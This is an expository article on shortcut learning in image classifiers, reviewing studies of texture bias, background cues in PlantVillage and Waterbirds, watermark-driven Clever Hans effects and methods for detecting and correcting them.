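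Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, varying the true share of disputed cases from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true share was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true shares of 50% or more but poorly below that. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land and water backgrounds, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of images was 51.1% with ordinary training, 53.9% with ACE at the lower minimum and 70.9% with ACE at the higher one. A user who knows little about the new images may therefore choose an unsuitable minimum. The team proposes estimating it from the loss on held-out images, but describes its selection rule as somewhat ad hoc.

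The six datasets don't include the tank pictures, so the paper supports the general approach but doesn't supply the figures missing from the post. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the heads may disagree about features unrelated to the intended concept. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that such methods depend heavily on the learning algorithm. Using the second-best choice lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and adding more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

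### Which cue training favours

In the legend, brightness and tanks predict the training labels equally well, yet the network learns brightness. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested whether networks consistently prefer one cue when several predict the labels equally well. They named their design WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes.

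Suppose every training image in class 1 is a small red square, every one in class 2 a medium green ellipse, and every one in class 3 a large blue triangle. Colour, shape and size each predict the class perfectly. The researchers then test the network on combinations it has never seen. If it puts a small blue triangle in class 3, it could be using either colour or shape, but each cue assigns a small blue ellipse to a different class. Over all combinations, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when the researchers grade it on colour and 33.3% when they grade it on shape or size.

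Scimeca and colleagues tried this with colour, shape, size and orientation on simple drawn figures. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each ten times from different random starting weights. All three scored close to 100% on colour. ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully explained their accuracy, so the networks probably used another cue that the researchers had not labelled.

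The proposed explanation is that training tends to find simple rules. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this in general, so the team counted the weights in the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation defeated even a network with 273,000. Earlier theoretical work suggests that the probability of getting a rule f by choosing weights at random has an upper limit of roughly

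2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the rule's complexity and a and b are constants, with a above zero. Each additional unit of complexity lowers this limit by the same factor, so far more settings of the weights should produce simple rules than complicated ones.

The team checked this by starting ResNet20 from weights that already used a particular cue, shifting those weights and retraining the network on the ambiguous images. Networks that started near a colour rule still learned colour after large shifts, while those that started near a shape, size or orientation rule moved towards colour as the shifts grew. However, networks kept using shape after larger shifts than they did size, although size came before shape in both the preference order and the complexity estimates. The evidence is also limited to four cues on artificial figures. Still, three very different architectures favoured colour,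 so convolution alone can't explain the preference. Average brightness is at least as simple to calculate as these colour classes, so it is plausible that the network in the legend would have learned brightness.

A cue's reliability, as well as its simplicity, affects whether a network uses it. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) describes an experiment in which a network favoured a low-level cue over an equally available but more abstract one. When the researchers added false patterns to the low-level cue, the network began to use the abstract one as well.

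### Texture against shape

The best-known work on this choice compares an object's texture with its shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 cue-conflict images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks (CNNs) sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22.1% of the time.

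They then trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's share of shape answers rose to 81%. Since the architecture had not changed, the change in training data caused the rise.

Another experiment suggests why networks trained on ordinary ImageNet rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues used a modified ResNet-50 that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant parts of a picture. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on repainted ones. Small surface details are therefore enough to classify many ImageNet photographs. Training on repainted images alone lowered the full network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet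 from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones gave 76.7%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues question the cue-conflict images. They point out that style transfer carried over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, and spread the texture across the background as well as the object. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

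Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

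| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet50 rows show an effect of training, because only the training procedure differs between them. But EfficientNet also had modern training and remained very sensitive to the loss of local shape, so architecture or network size may also matter. The kind of training image also changed the result. ResNet50 networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

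The title of the 2025 paper claims more than this comparison can support, because the alterations differed in strength. In a check on 800 images, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the measured texture, but the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the measured shape. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling partly because shuffling removed more information. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues but do not eliminate them.

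Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the 2018 test. Its score is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues then made separate, cleaner images of shapes and textures, and the same networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The higher figure for textures doesn't establish a preference for texture either, because the shapes and textures came from different categories of object.

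These objections weaken the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. They have less effect on the comparison between ordinary and repainted training images, since the same flawed test produced very different results for the two versions of ResNet-50.

### How reliable the cue is during training

Repainting ImageNet made texture almost useless as a predictor. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied in steps how reliably texture predicted the class. They paired each class with a texture and set the probability p that an image carried its own class's texture. With ten classes, texture provides no information about the label at p = 0.10 and always identifies it at p = 1. They then tested the networks on images whose object and texture indicated different classes.

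A small convolutional network and a small transformer both learned to rely on texture when they were trained to classify drawn shapes with highly predictive textures. On images where shape and texture conflicted, they identified the shape only 5.6% and 3.8% of the time, respectively. When the convolutional network first trained on shapes with random textures, it identified the shape in 81.2% of the conflicting images.

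Architecture had a clearer effect on handwritten digits. After early training with perfectly predictive textures, a small convolutional network identified 3.2% of the conflicting digits correctly, compared with 48.0% for a small network that used attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate patches. When texture was a poor guide in early training (p = 0.25), the figures rose to 63.3% and 95.4%.

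Park and colleagues also laid textures over small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, and trained two convolutional networks from scratch. The table shows the networks' average results on conflicting images, before and after further training on images whose textures strongly predicted the label.

| Early reliability of texture | Further training | Answers matching the object | Answers matching the texture |
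|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 | None | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| p = 0.75 | None | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| p = 0.10 | 1 pass through the data | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| p = 0.10 | 48 passes | 0% | 100% |

Early training with an unreliable texture helped, but a single pass through the biased images removed most of the benefit. When the images were degraded but the texture remained fully reliable (p = 1), the networks identified none of the conflicting objects, even before the further training. The textures were artificial and the networks fairly small, so the exact figures may not hold for natural cues.

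The loss of the early benefit matters to anyone who adapts a pretrained model. A CLIP vision transformer came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests, but the CLIP model in the tank reconstruction failed after fine-tuning on images in which brightness predicted every label.

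## Classifiers that recognise an object by its background

Some programs try to identify a leaf's disease from a photograph. Many of them learn from PlantVillage, a free collection of about 54,300 photographs of leaves from 14 crops. Each of its 38 classes pairs a crop with a disease or with the label "healthy". *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, 2016) reports that a convolutional network trained on the collection reached 99.35% accuracy on held-out images.

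### Diagnosis from eight pixels of paper

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) tested how well a classifier could do without seeing the leaf. Noyan reduced each photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, which together make up less than 0.1% of the background. A random forest trained on 80% of these reduced images classified 49.0% of the rest correctly, whereas guessing among the 38 classes would give 2.6%. On handwritten digits from MNIST, which have a uniform background, the same procedure scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

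The 2.6% baseline is a little low because it assumes classes of equal size. The largest class, orange leaves with citrus greening, has 5,507 images, so a program that always chose it would be right about 10% of the time. The classifier using eight pixels was still right almost five times as often.

The photography method probably explains the result. *An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015) describes how technicians visited field trials of crops infected with a single disease, picked leaves, laid them on grey or black paper and photographed them outdoors. Suppose they photographed early blight on a cloudy morning and late blight on a sunny afternoon. The background paper would be darker in one class than in the other, and a classifier could use that difference to tell the diseases apart.

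Hughes and Salathé sought both sun and cloud because farmers would take pictures in all kinds of light. But this variety would have broken the link between light and disease only if the technicians had photographed every disease in every kind of light. PlantVillage therefore seems to have a real version of the problem in the tank legend, although this is an inference from the procedure, since Hughes and Salathé don't list the individual sessions.

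Near-duplicates may also have raised Noyan's figure. The technicians usually took four to seven photographs of each leaf, and Noyan split the images at random, so the training set would often have contained another picture of a test leaf on the same sheet of paper. Mohanty and colleagues had records of which pictures showed the same leaf for 41,112 images, and they kept those of each leaf together in either the training set or the test set.

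### Masking the background

Mohanty and colleagues had already worried that their network might be learning the conditions in which the photos were taken. They blacked out everything except the leaf and retrained the network. Accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 99.2%, so the network evidently didn't need the background. However, the light that falls on the background also falls on the leaf, so masking removes only part of the cue. Noyan calls this *capture bias*, an effect of the camera, the light and the photographer's habits, and distinguishes it from a link between an object and its natural surroundings.

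Noyan trained classifiers on a single number, the blurriness of the image, to show that capture bias survives masking. The classifiers scored 11.7% on whole images, 10.8% on backgrounds and 10.0% on leaves alone. This is weak evidence, since a classifier that always named the largest class would score about as well. A better reason for concern is that Mohanty and colleagues found very strong colour casts in parts of the collection and corrected them while masking.

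Even after masking and colour correction, the network did poorly on photographs from elsewhere. Mohanty and colleagues measured an accuracy of 31.4% on 121 images from online sources, and expected larger and more varied data to fix the problem. Noyan warns that new images can bring new cues, and cites an extended collection of 58 classes in which 28 contained only laboratory photographs and 18 only field photographs. A network could therefore rule out many classes by recognising the setting.

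Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, combined masking with random backgrounds by training a network on equal shares of original images, leaves on black and leaves on blurred noise, drawn from 15 PlantVillage classes. The network scored 98.97% on the originals, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone, where guessing would give 6.7%. Some of the background score may come from the shape of the leaf, because the background images contain a black silhouette where the leaf was cut out. They report these three scores only for the retrained network, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The high score on leaves alone also doesn't rule out that the network uses a lighting cue on the leaf itself.

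Researchers still disagree about the plain backgrounds. *ConvGeM-next*, which describes a plant-disease network, says that they keep learning focused on disease. *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition* acknowledges that they may introduce cues of their own. Noyan advises identifying such nuisance factors before taking any photographs, then holding them constant or randomising them. For existing collections, Noyan recommends a separate test set that matches the intended use.

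### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet

In ordinary photographs, the background is often really connected to the object, as water is to fish. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much image classifiers use that connection. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, insect and fish. They made background-only images by replacing the rectangle containing the object with copies of a strip of background.

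Networks trained on background-only images, with a filled rectangle in place of the object, classified roughly 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The rectangle revealed a little about the object's size, and a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the background-only images. Most of the remaining accuracy presumably came from the scenery.

That experiment shows that backgrounds contain useful information, but not that a network trained on whole photographs uses it. To test this, the team pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs of either the same class or a random class. Both versions contained the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class. The table shows the results for two copies of ResNet-50.

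| Training images | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Only the nine broad classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the dependence. Neither finer classes nor more images had much effect on their own.

In a search for the most misleading backgrounds, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because a single success among many attempts was enough for an object to count. Still, some individual backgrounds were very effective. The strongest insect background made the network label up to 52% of other objects "insect".

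The network classified about 35% of the images correctly in their original form but misclassified them when the object stood on a random background. This figure probably overstates how often the network needed the original background, because some of the failures may have come from a misleading new background or a poor cut-out.

Training on random backgrounds reduced the classifiers' reliance on background. It raised accuracy on images with randomly swapped backgrounds by 17.3 points and lowered accuracy on background-only images to about 15%. It also lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background helped identify the object. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones made better use of backgrounds but were also less easily misled by them.

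### Small sets of pixels that are enough

Xiao and colleagues decided in advance to separate object from background. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, instead searched for whichever pixels were enough for a confident answer. Let f_c(x) be the probability that a network assigns to class c for image x, and let x_S be the image with every pixel outside a set S masked. They looked for a small set S that satisfies

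f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen level of confidence. The search starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixels whose loss reduces the confidence least. For large images, it estimates this from the gradient and masks many pixels at once.

Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, needed on average only 9.14% of an image's pixels to classify it with 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object. They traced the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and were patches of sky in one of a traffic light. Many others lay along the image borders, which can carry cues of their own.

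Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for strong confidence based on pixels that mean nothing to a person. They tested whether this was just overconfidence by training new networks on the selected pixels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 trained and tested on 5% of each image's pixels reached 92.49% accuracy, against 92.52% with full images. People identified only 19.2% of such images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are valid statistics of the benchmark, because they hold in both training and held-out images.

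One weakness of the retraining experiment is that a trained network chose which pixels to keep. Their arrangement could therefore reveal that network's answer, and the second network could learn to use it. Pixels chosen at random can't reveal the class in this way, and with 5% of them kept, accuracy was still about 50%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

A set of pixels sufficient for a confident answer may not be the only evidence a network uses. A network that confidently identifies a panda from the bamboo alone might be equally confident from the panda's face. Carter and colleagues found that sets chosen for one network usually didn't work for another, even one with the same design. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. Randomly removing a fifth of the pixels during training and testing had a similar effect. For ResNet18, it lowered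 ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

### Waterbirds and the worst-off group

When designers already know which background is misleading, they can change the training objective. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The network has to say whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

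| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would be right for 95% of these images and wrong for every image in the two small groups. Like the cows away from grass, those 240 images have little influence on the average loss. Group-robust training, or group DRO, replaces the average with the loss of the group that fares worst:

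R_worst(f) = max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) drawn from P_g

Here P_g is the distribution of images in group g. Suppose a second rule uses the bird itself and misclassifies 10% of the images in each group. The background rule has the lower average error, 5% against 10%. But its worst-group error is 100%, so group DRO selects the second rule.

In the original experiments, ordinary training produced an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Group DRO with the usual settings raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%, because a large network can memorise all the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the maximum group loss instead of the average leaves little to improve.

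Sagawa and colleagues prevented this memorisation with a much stronger penalty on large weights. Group DRO then reached 84.6% on the worst group, while ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%. Stopping training early instead gave 86.0% for group DRO and 6.7% for ordinary training. The restricted network could no longer fit every image, so ordinary training lost accuracy on the small groups, while group DRO kept it high. Average accuracy under group DRO was 96.6% with the penalty and 93.2% with early stopping.

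### The cost of knowing the cue

To use group DRO, someone must suspect that the classifier relies on the background, sort the backgrounds into groups and label every training image with its group. For PlantVillage, nobody would have known to record the brightness of the paper. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that all but one of the correction methods it compared need group labels.

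The training set must also contain exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained networks on Waterbirds with and without its two small groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They compared methods including DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on data balanced across the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

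| Training method | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |

If the training images include no birds on unusual backgrounds, group DRO and DFR have no examples that separate the bird from its background. Roder and Schweighofer's method creates them. People roughly mark the bird in each of 287 images, and a small network learns from these to find the birds in the rest. The program then cuts out the birds, fills the holes left in the backgrounds, and pastes the birds onto backgrounds at random. The method reached 92.2% accuracy even when the original images included no such exceptions. The marking has to include the whole bird, because accuracy fell sharply when parts of birds remained in the backgrounds. The method doesn't need labels for land and water, but its user must still know that the unwanted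 cue is in the background.

Large pretrained models still have this problem. A CLIP model with no training on Waterbirds scored 31.5% on the dataset's worst group. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both pictures and text, scored 70.6% with an instruction to ignore the background and much lower without it. CLIP did far better on a similar test with dog breeds, which Roder and Schweighofer attribute to the many dog pictures in its training data.

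Other researchers try to find the exceptions automatically. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a procedure that flagged 462 training images, of which 169 were true exceptions. Rebalancing the data with these imperfect labels raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true labels. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), DISC, which doesn't use group labels, reached 88.7%, close to group DRO's 89.9%. These results suggest that labelling every image may not be essential. But researchers who work on Waterbirds already know the cue, and they need group labels to calculate the worst-group score, so a team that doesn't know its cue can't use that score as a guide.

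Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier with ordinary training identified 12.5% of waterbirds on land, far below Roder and Schweighofer's 74.9% for the worst group. Using a language model to guide the training raised the 12.5% to 20.2% at best.

Even correct group labels can hide differences within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most robust methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within a small group changed. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), worst-group accuracy was 64.0% with a training set of easy examples and 52.2% with a set of difficult ones, although both sets had the same group proportions.

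### When background is legitimate evidence

Xiao and colleagues point out that people use context too, and may need it when an object is blurred. The Waterbirds counts show how using context can be reasonable. Of the 1,241 training images with water, 1,057 show waterbirds, so the background alone gives odds of 5.7 to 1 for a waterbird. Suppose a bird's visible details are independent of the background for each kind of bird. If those details are 100 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird, the combined odds are about 17 to 1 for a landbird, and the classifier can answer correctly despite the water. If the bird is a distant blur whose details favour a landbird by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are still 2.9 to 1 for a waterbird.

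For pictures from the same source, "waterbird" would be the best guess for that blur, but the guess becomes unreliable where the link between bird and background is weaker. Relying on the background therefore requires a reason to expect the link to hold in the new place. Birds' habitats provide one, at least within a region. The paper under a PlantVillage leaf does not, because a farmer's photograph won't reproduce the conditions of the session in which that leaf was photographed.

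Whether a classifier should use the background also depends on its purpose. A visitor identifying a bird on a lake benefits from a classifier that takes the lake into account. An ecologist studying whether a species has moved into a new habitat needs a classifier that judges the animal itself, because one that relies on the usual habitat will tend to miss sightings in the new one.

Developers can also give a classifier context as separate information, instead of letting it rely on cues they haven't noticed. For example, farmers usually know which crop they have planted. When Mohanty and colleagues supplied the crop for each of their 121 online images, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 47.9%, at least partly because fewer diagnoses remained possible.

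## Classifiers that read watermarks, borders and compression traces

A copyright tag can predict the label of a photograph if one website supplied many of the pictures. Unlike a lake, which is reasonable evidence for a waterbird because waterbirds live on water, the tag has no connection to the animal. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a tag in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. About a fifth of its horse pictures had the tag at the bottom or bottom left, and these came from one horse-themed website.

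The team compared two classifiers on the collection's 20 categories. The first was a Fisher vector model, an older design that describes small patches of a picture, summarises the descriptions for each of eight regions, and gives each summary its own weights. The second was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. They were scored by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a category above the rest. Their scores for horses were almost the same, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network, but the Fisher vector model relied heavily on the tag.

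Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces.

### How relevance travels back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated attribution maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score for a category among the pixels:

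1. The program runs the picture through the classifier and records how much each unit contributes to each unit in the next layer.
2. It assigns the whole score for the category, say "horse", to the output unit as its relevance.
3. It divides that relevance among the units feeding the output, in proportion to their contributions.
4. It adds up the shares each unit has received, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

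If z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, the relevance of unit i is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Suppose the score for "horse" is 2.0, with one unit contributing 1.5 and another 0.5. The first unit gets four fifths of its input from the corner with the tag and one fifth from the horse, so the corner receives 1.2 and the horse 0.3. The second unit responds only to the horse, so the horse receives all 0.5. The totals are 1.2 for the corner and 0.8 for the horse, which still add up to 2.0.

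Researchers can choose among several versions of the rule, which treat negative contributions differently. For the Fisher vector model, the last step spreads relevance evenly over each patch, so its maps are coarser than the network's. Even so, the two models' maps clearly differed for a picture of a horse and rider. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner.

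The team then edited pictures to check the maps. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model labelled it "horse". Across the test set, it also found a much larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones.

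Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one classifier used the tag. One is that the Fisher vector model has separate weights for each region, which makes it easy to learn that a pattern matters in one corner. The other is that the network had already been trained on ImageNet's many animal pictures, including zebras and sorrel horses. Since the classifiers differed in design and earlier training, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

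### Grouping the maps

Somebody still has to notice the bright corner, and few people could study thousands of maps one by one. The team therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar maps so that a person needs to examine only a few from each group. The program shrinks every map to a grid of 20 by 20 values and links it to the maps most like it. Let w_ij be 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and let d_i be the number of links to map i. The program builds a matrix L with the numbers d_i on its diagonal and −w_ij everywhere else. For any list of numbers v, one for each map,

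vᵀLv = Σ (v_i − v_j)², summed over all linked pairs

This is zero only if v has the same value throughout each connected group. Each separate group adds one independent way to choose such a v, so L has one zero eigenvalue per group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

For the Fisher vector model's horse maps, clear jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The analysis identified four ways of recognising a horse: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in portrait pictures, and by the tag in landscape pictures. The network's maps formed one main group. The photographs themselves also formed one main group, so grouping them would not have exposed the tag, even though it was plainly visible.

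The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by hand, so finding it again was a test of the method. The method also revealed a cue they had missed, which the neural network used. The network needed square inputs, so the team had extended each picture by copying the pixels along its edge. In pictures of aeroplanes in flight, this produced smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted those bands.

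Changing the padding confirmed that it affected the network's score for "aeroplane". Replacing the copied pixels with random noise lowered the score most, and replacing them with sky blue lowered it much less. In pictures without aeroplanes, adding bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, but the team warned that the network might detect aeroplanes in pictures of empty sky.

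The grouping compares maps position by position, so it suits cues that stay in one place, such as a tag or a border. A person still has to decide whether a group represents a legitimate cue.

### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now start from a model that learned without labels for the task, and they can inherit the cues that model relies on. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such cues in several of these models. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

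Such a model turns a picture x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and the similarity of two pictures is the sum of Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′) over all positions k in the list. The team extended relevance propagation to divide this similarity among pairs of patches, one from each picture. In PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model further trained on medical images and captions, two X-rays of COVID-19 patients were similar largely because both contained written annotations. X-ray classifiers can exploit hospital markers in a similar way.

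A COVID-19 classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's output had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases. All the positive X-rays came from a multi-source collection, while most of the negative ones came from an older collection. The classifier made no mistakes on the older collection but wrongly labelled 40% of the negative X-rays from the multi-source collection as positive.

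The researchers tested general-purpose models on eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. The maps showed that CLIP used a logo in the corner of garbage-truck pictures, and that all the models trained without labels responded to people in the fish pictures. The team added a logo to every truck picture so that it would no longer be a useful cue. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the categories. The table gives accuracy before and after these changes.

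| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP without text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Each model's training task helps explain the cues it uses. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so writing in a picture is often useful. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar outputs for two altered crops of one picture, and a person in the middle often appears in both. The fish results need some caution because the model trained with labels also lost 2 points, so pictures with people may simply be harder. The evidence for the logo is stronger because only CLIP lost much accuracy, and the loss almost disappeared when the team removed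 the features in an early layer that responded most to text.

Kauffmann and colleagues found another hidden cue in D2Neighbors, a program that detects factory defects. It scores each product photograph by its pixel differences from photographs of defect-free products and reports a defect if the score exceeds a threshold. The team had shrunk the pictures with a crude method that left fine pixel noise, which added to every score. Suppose noise adds 10 to each score, a defect adds 4 and the threshold is 12. A defective item then scores 14 and fails inspection. If a better shrinking method halves the noise, the same item scores 9 and passes.

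When the researchers switched to a smoother method, the program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although the pictures had improved. Blurring the input first prevented almost all of this increase. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, had earlier proposed combining several kinds of detector so that their weaknesses cancel out.

### The leopards' dark edge

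In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) simulated image classifiers for quantum and optical hardware and trained them on ten categories from Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. Their attribution method takes a category's probability, subtracts the probability it would have for an input with no information, and divides the remainder exactly among the numbers that encode the picture. Some of those numbers represent the picture's average colours and belong to no particular pixel, so the attribution maps leave out their contribution.

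In the maps of one simulated quantum classifier, the evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge. The top row of the leopard photographs was dark, with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 in the row below and 150 in the top row of the other categories. A two-pixel border made up 23% of the picture's area but held a median of 89% of the net evidence for "leopard".

Tongloy and Jomtarak replaced the ring with each picture's average colour. Accuracy on leopards dropped to 10%, and accuracy over all ten categories dropped from 62% to 47%. Leopards made up a tenth of the test pictures, so their drop can account for at most 9 of those 15 points. The change must therefore have lowered accuracy on other categories too, either because their borders held useful information or because the blank ring itself caused errors.

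The researchers then trimmed 4% from every side and retrained the model. The border's median share of the leopard evidence fell to 0.17, less than its share of the area, and the evidence moved to the animal's body and legs. They also added random cropping to the training, so trimming may not explain the whole change.

Tongloy and Jomtarak acknowledge that the test set guided this repair. They first saw the dark edge in maps of test pictures, measured it on those pictures, chose the trim, and then tested the new models on the same pictures. The accuracy figures after trimming, which they call exploratory, may therefore be too favourable. They had already used every picture in the ten categories, so they had none left for another test. A later check on the training pictures found the same dark row, with the border holding a median 0.98 of the leopard evidence. This confirms that the cue existed,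 but the test set is still not independent of the repair.

### Lens, camera and compression traces

Some cues are almost invisible even to a person who knows about them, unlike the dark edge, which was easy to see once the maps had revealed it. Carl Doersch, Abhinav Gupta and Alexei Efros reported one such faint cue in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), an early study of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from a task made from the pictures themselves. Their network received two patches from one photograph and had to predict where the second lay relative to the first. They hoped this would force it to learn what objects look like.

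Researchers trained a network to work out the relative positions of patches cut from a photograph. They left gaps between the patches and shifted them slightly so that the network couldn't just follow lines from one to the other. But a camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, an effect called chromatic aberration, so the green part of a picture can be slightly out of line with the red and blue parts. The misalignment depends on the distance from the centre, so a network that detects it can estimate where each patch came from and solve the puzzle without recognising anything. The researchers noticed that some patches had their closest matches at the same position in other photographs, whatever those photographs showed. To fix this, they tried reducing the difference between green and magenta, and also tried randomly discarding two of the three colour channels.

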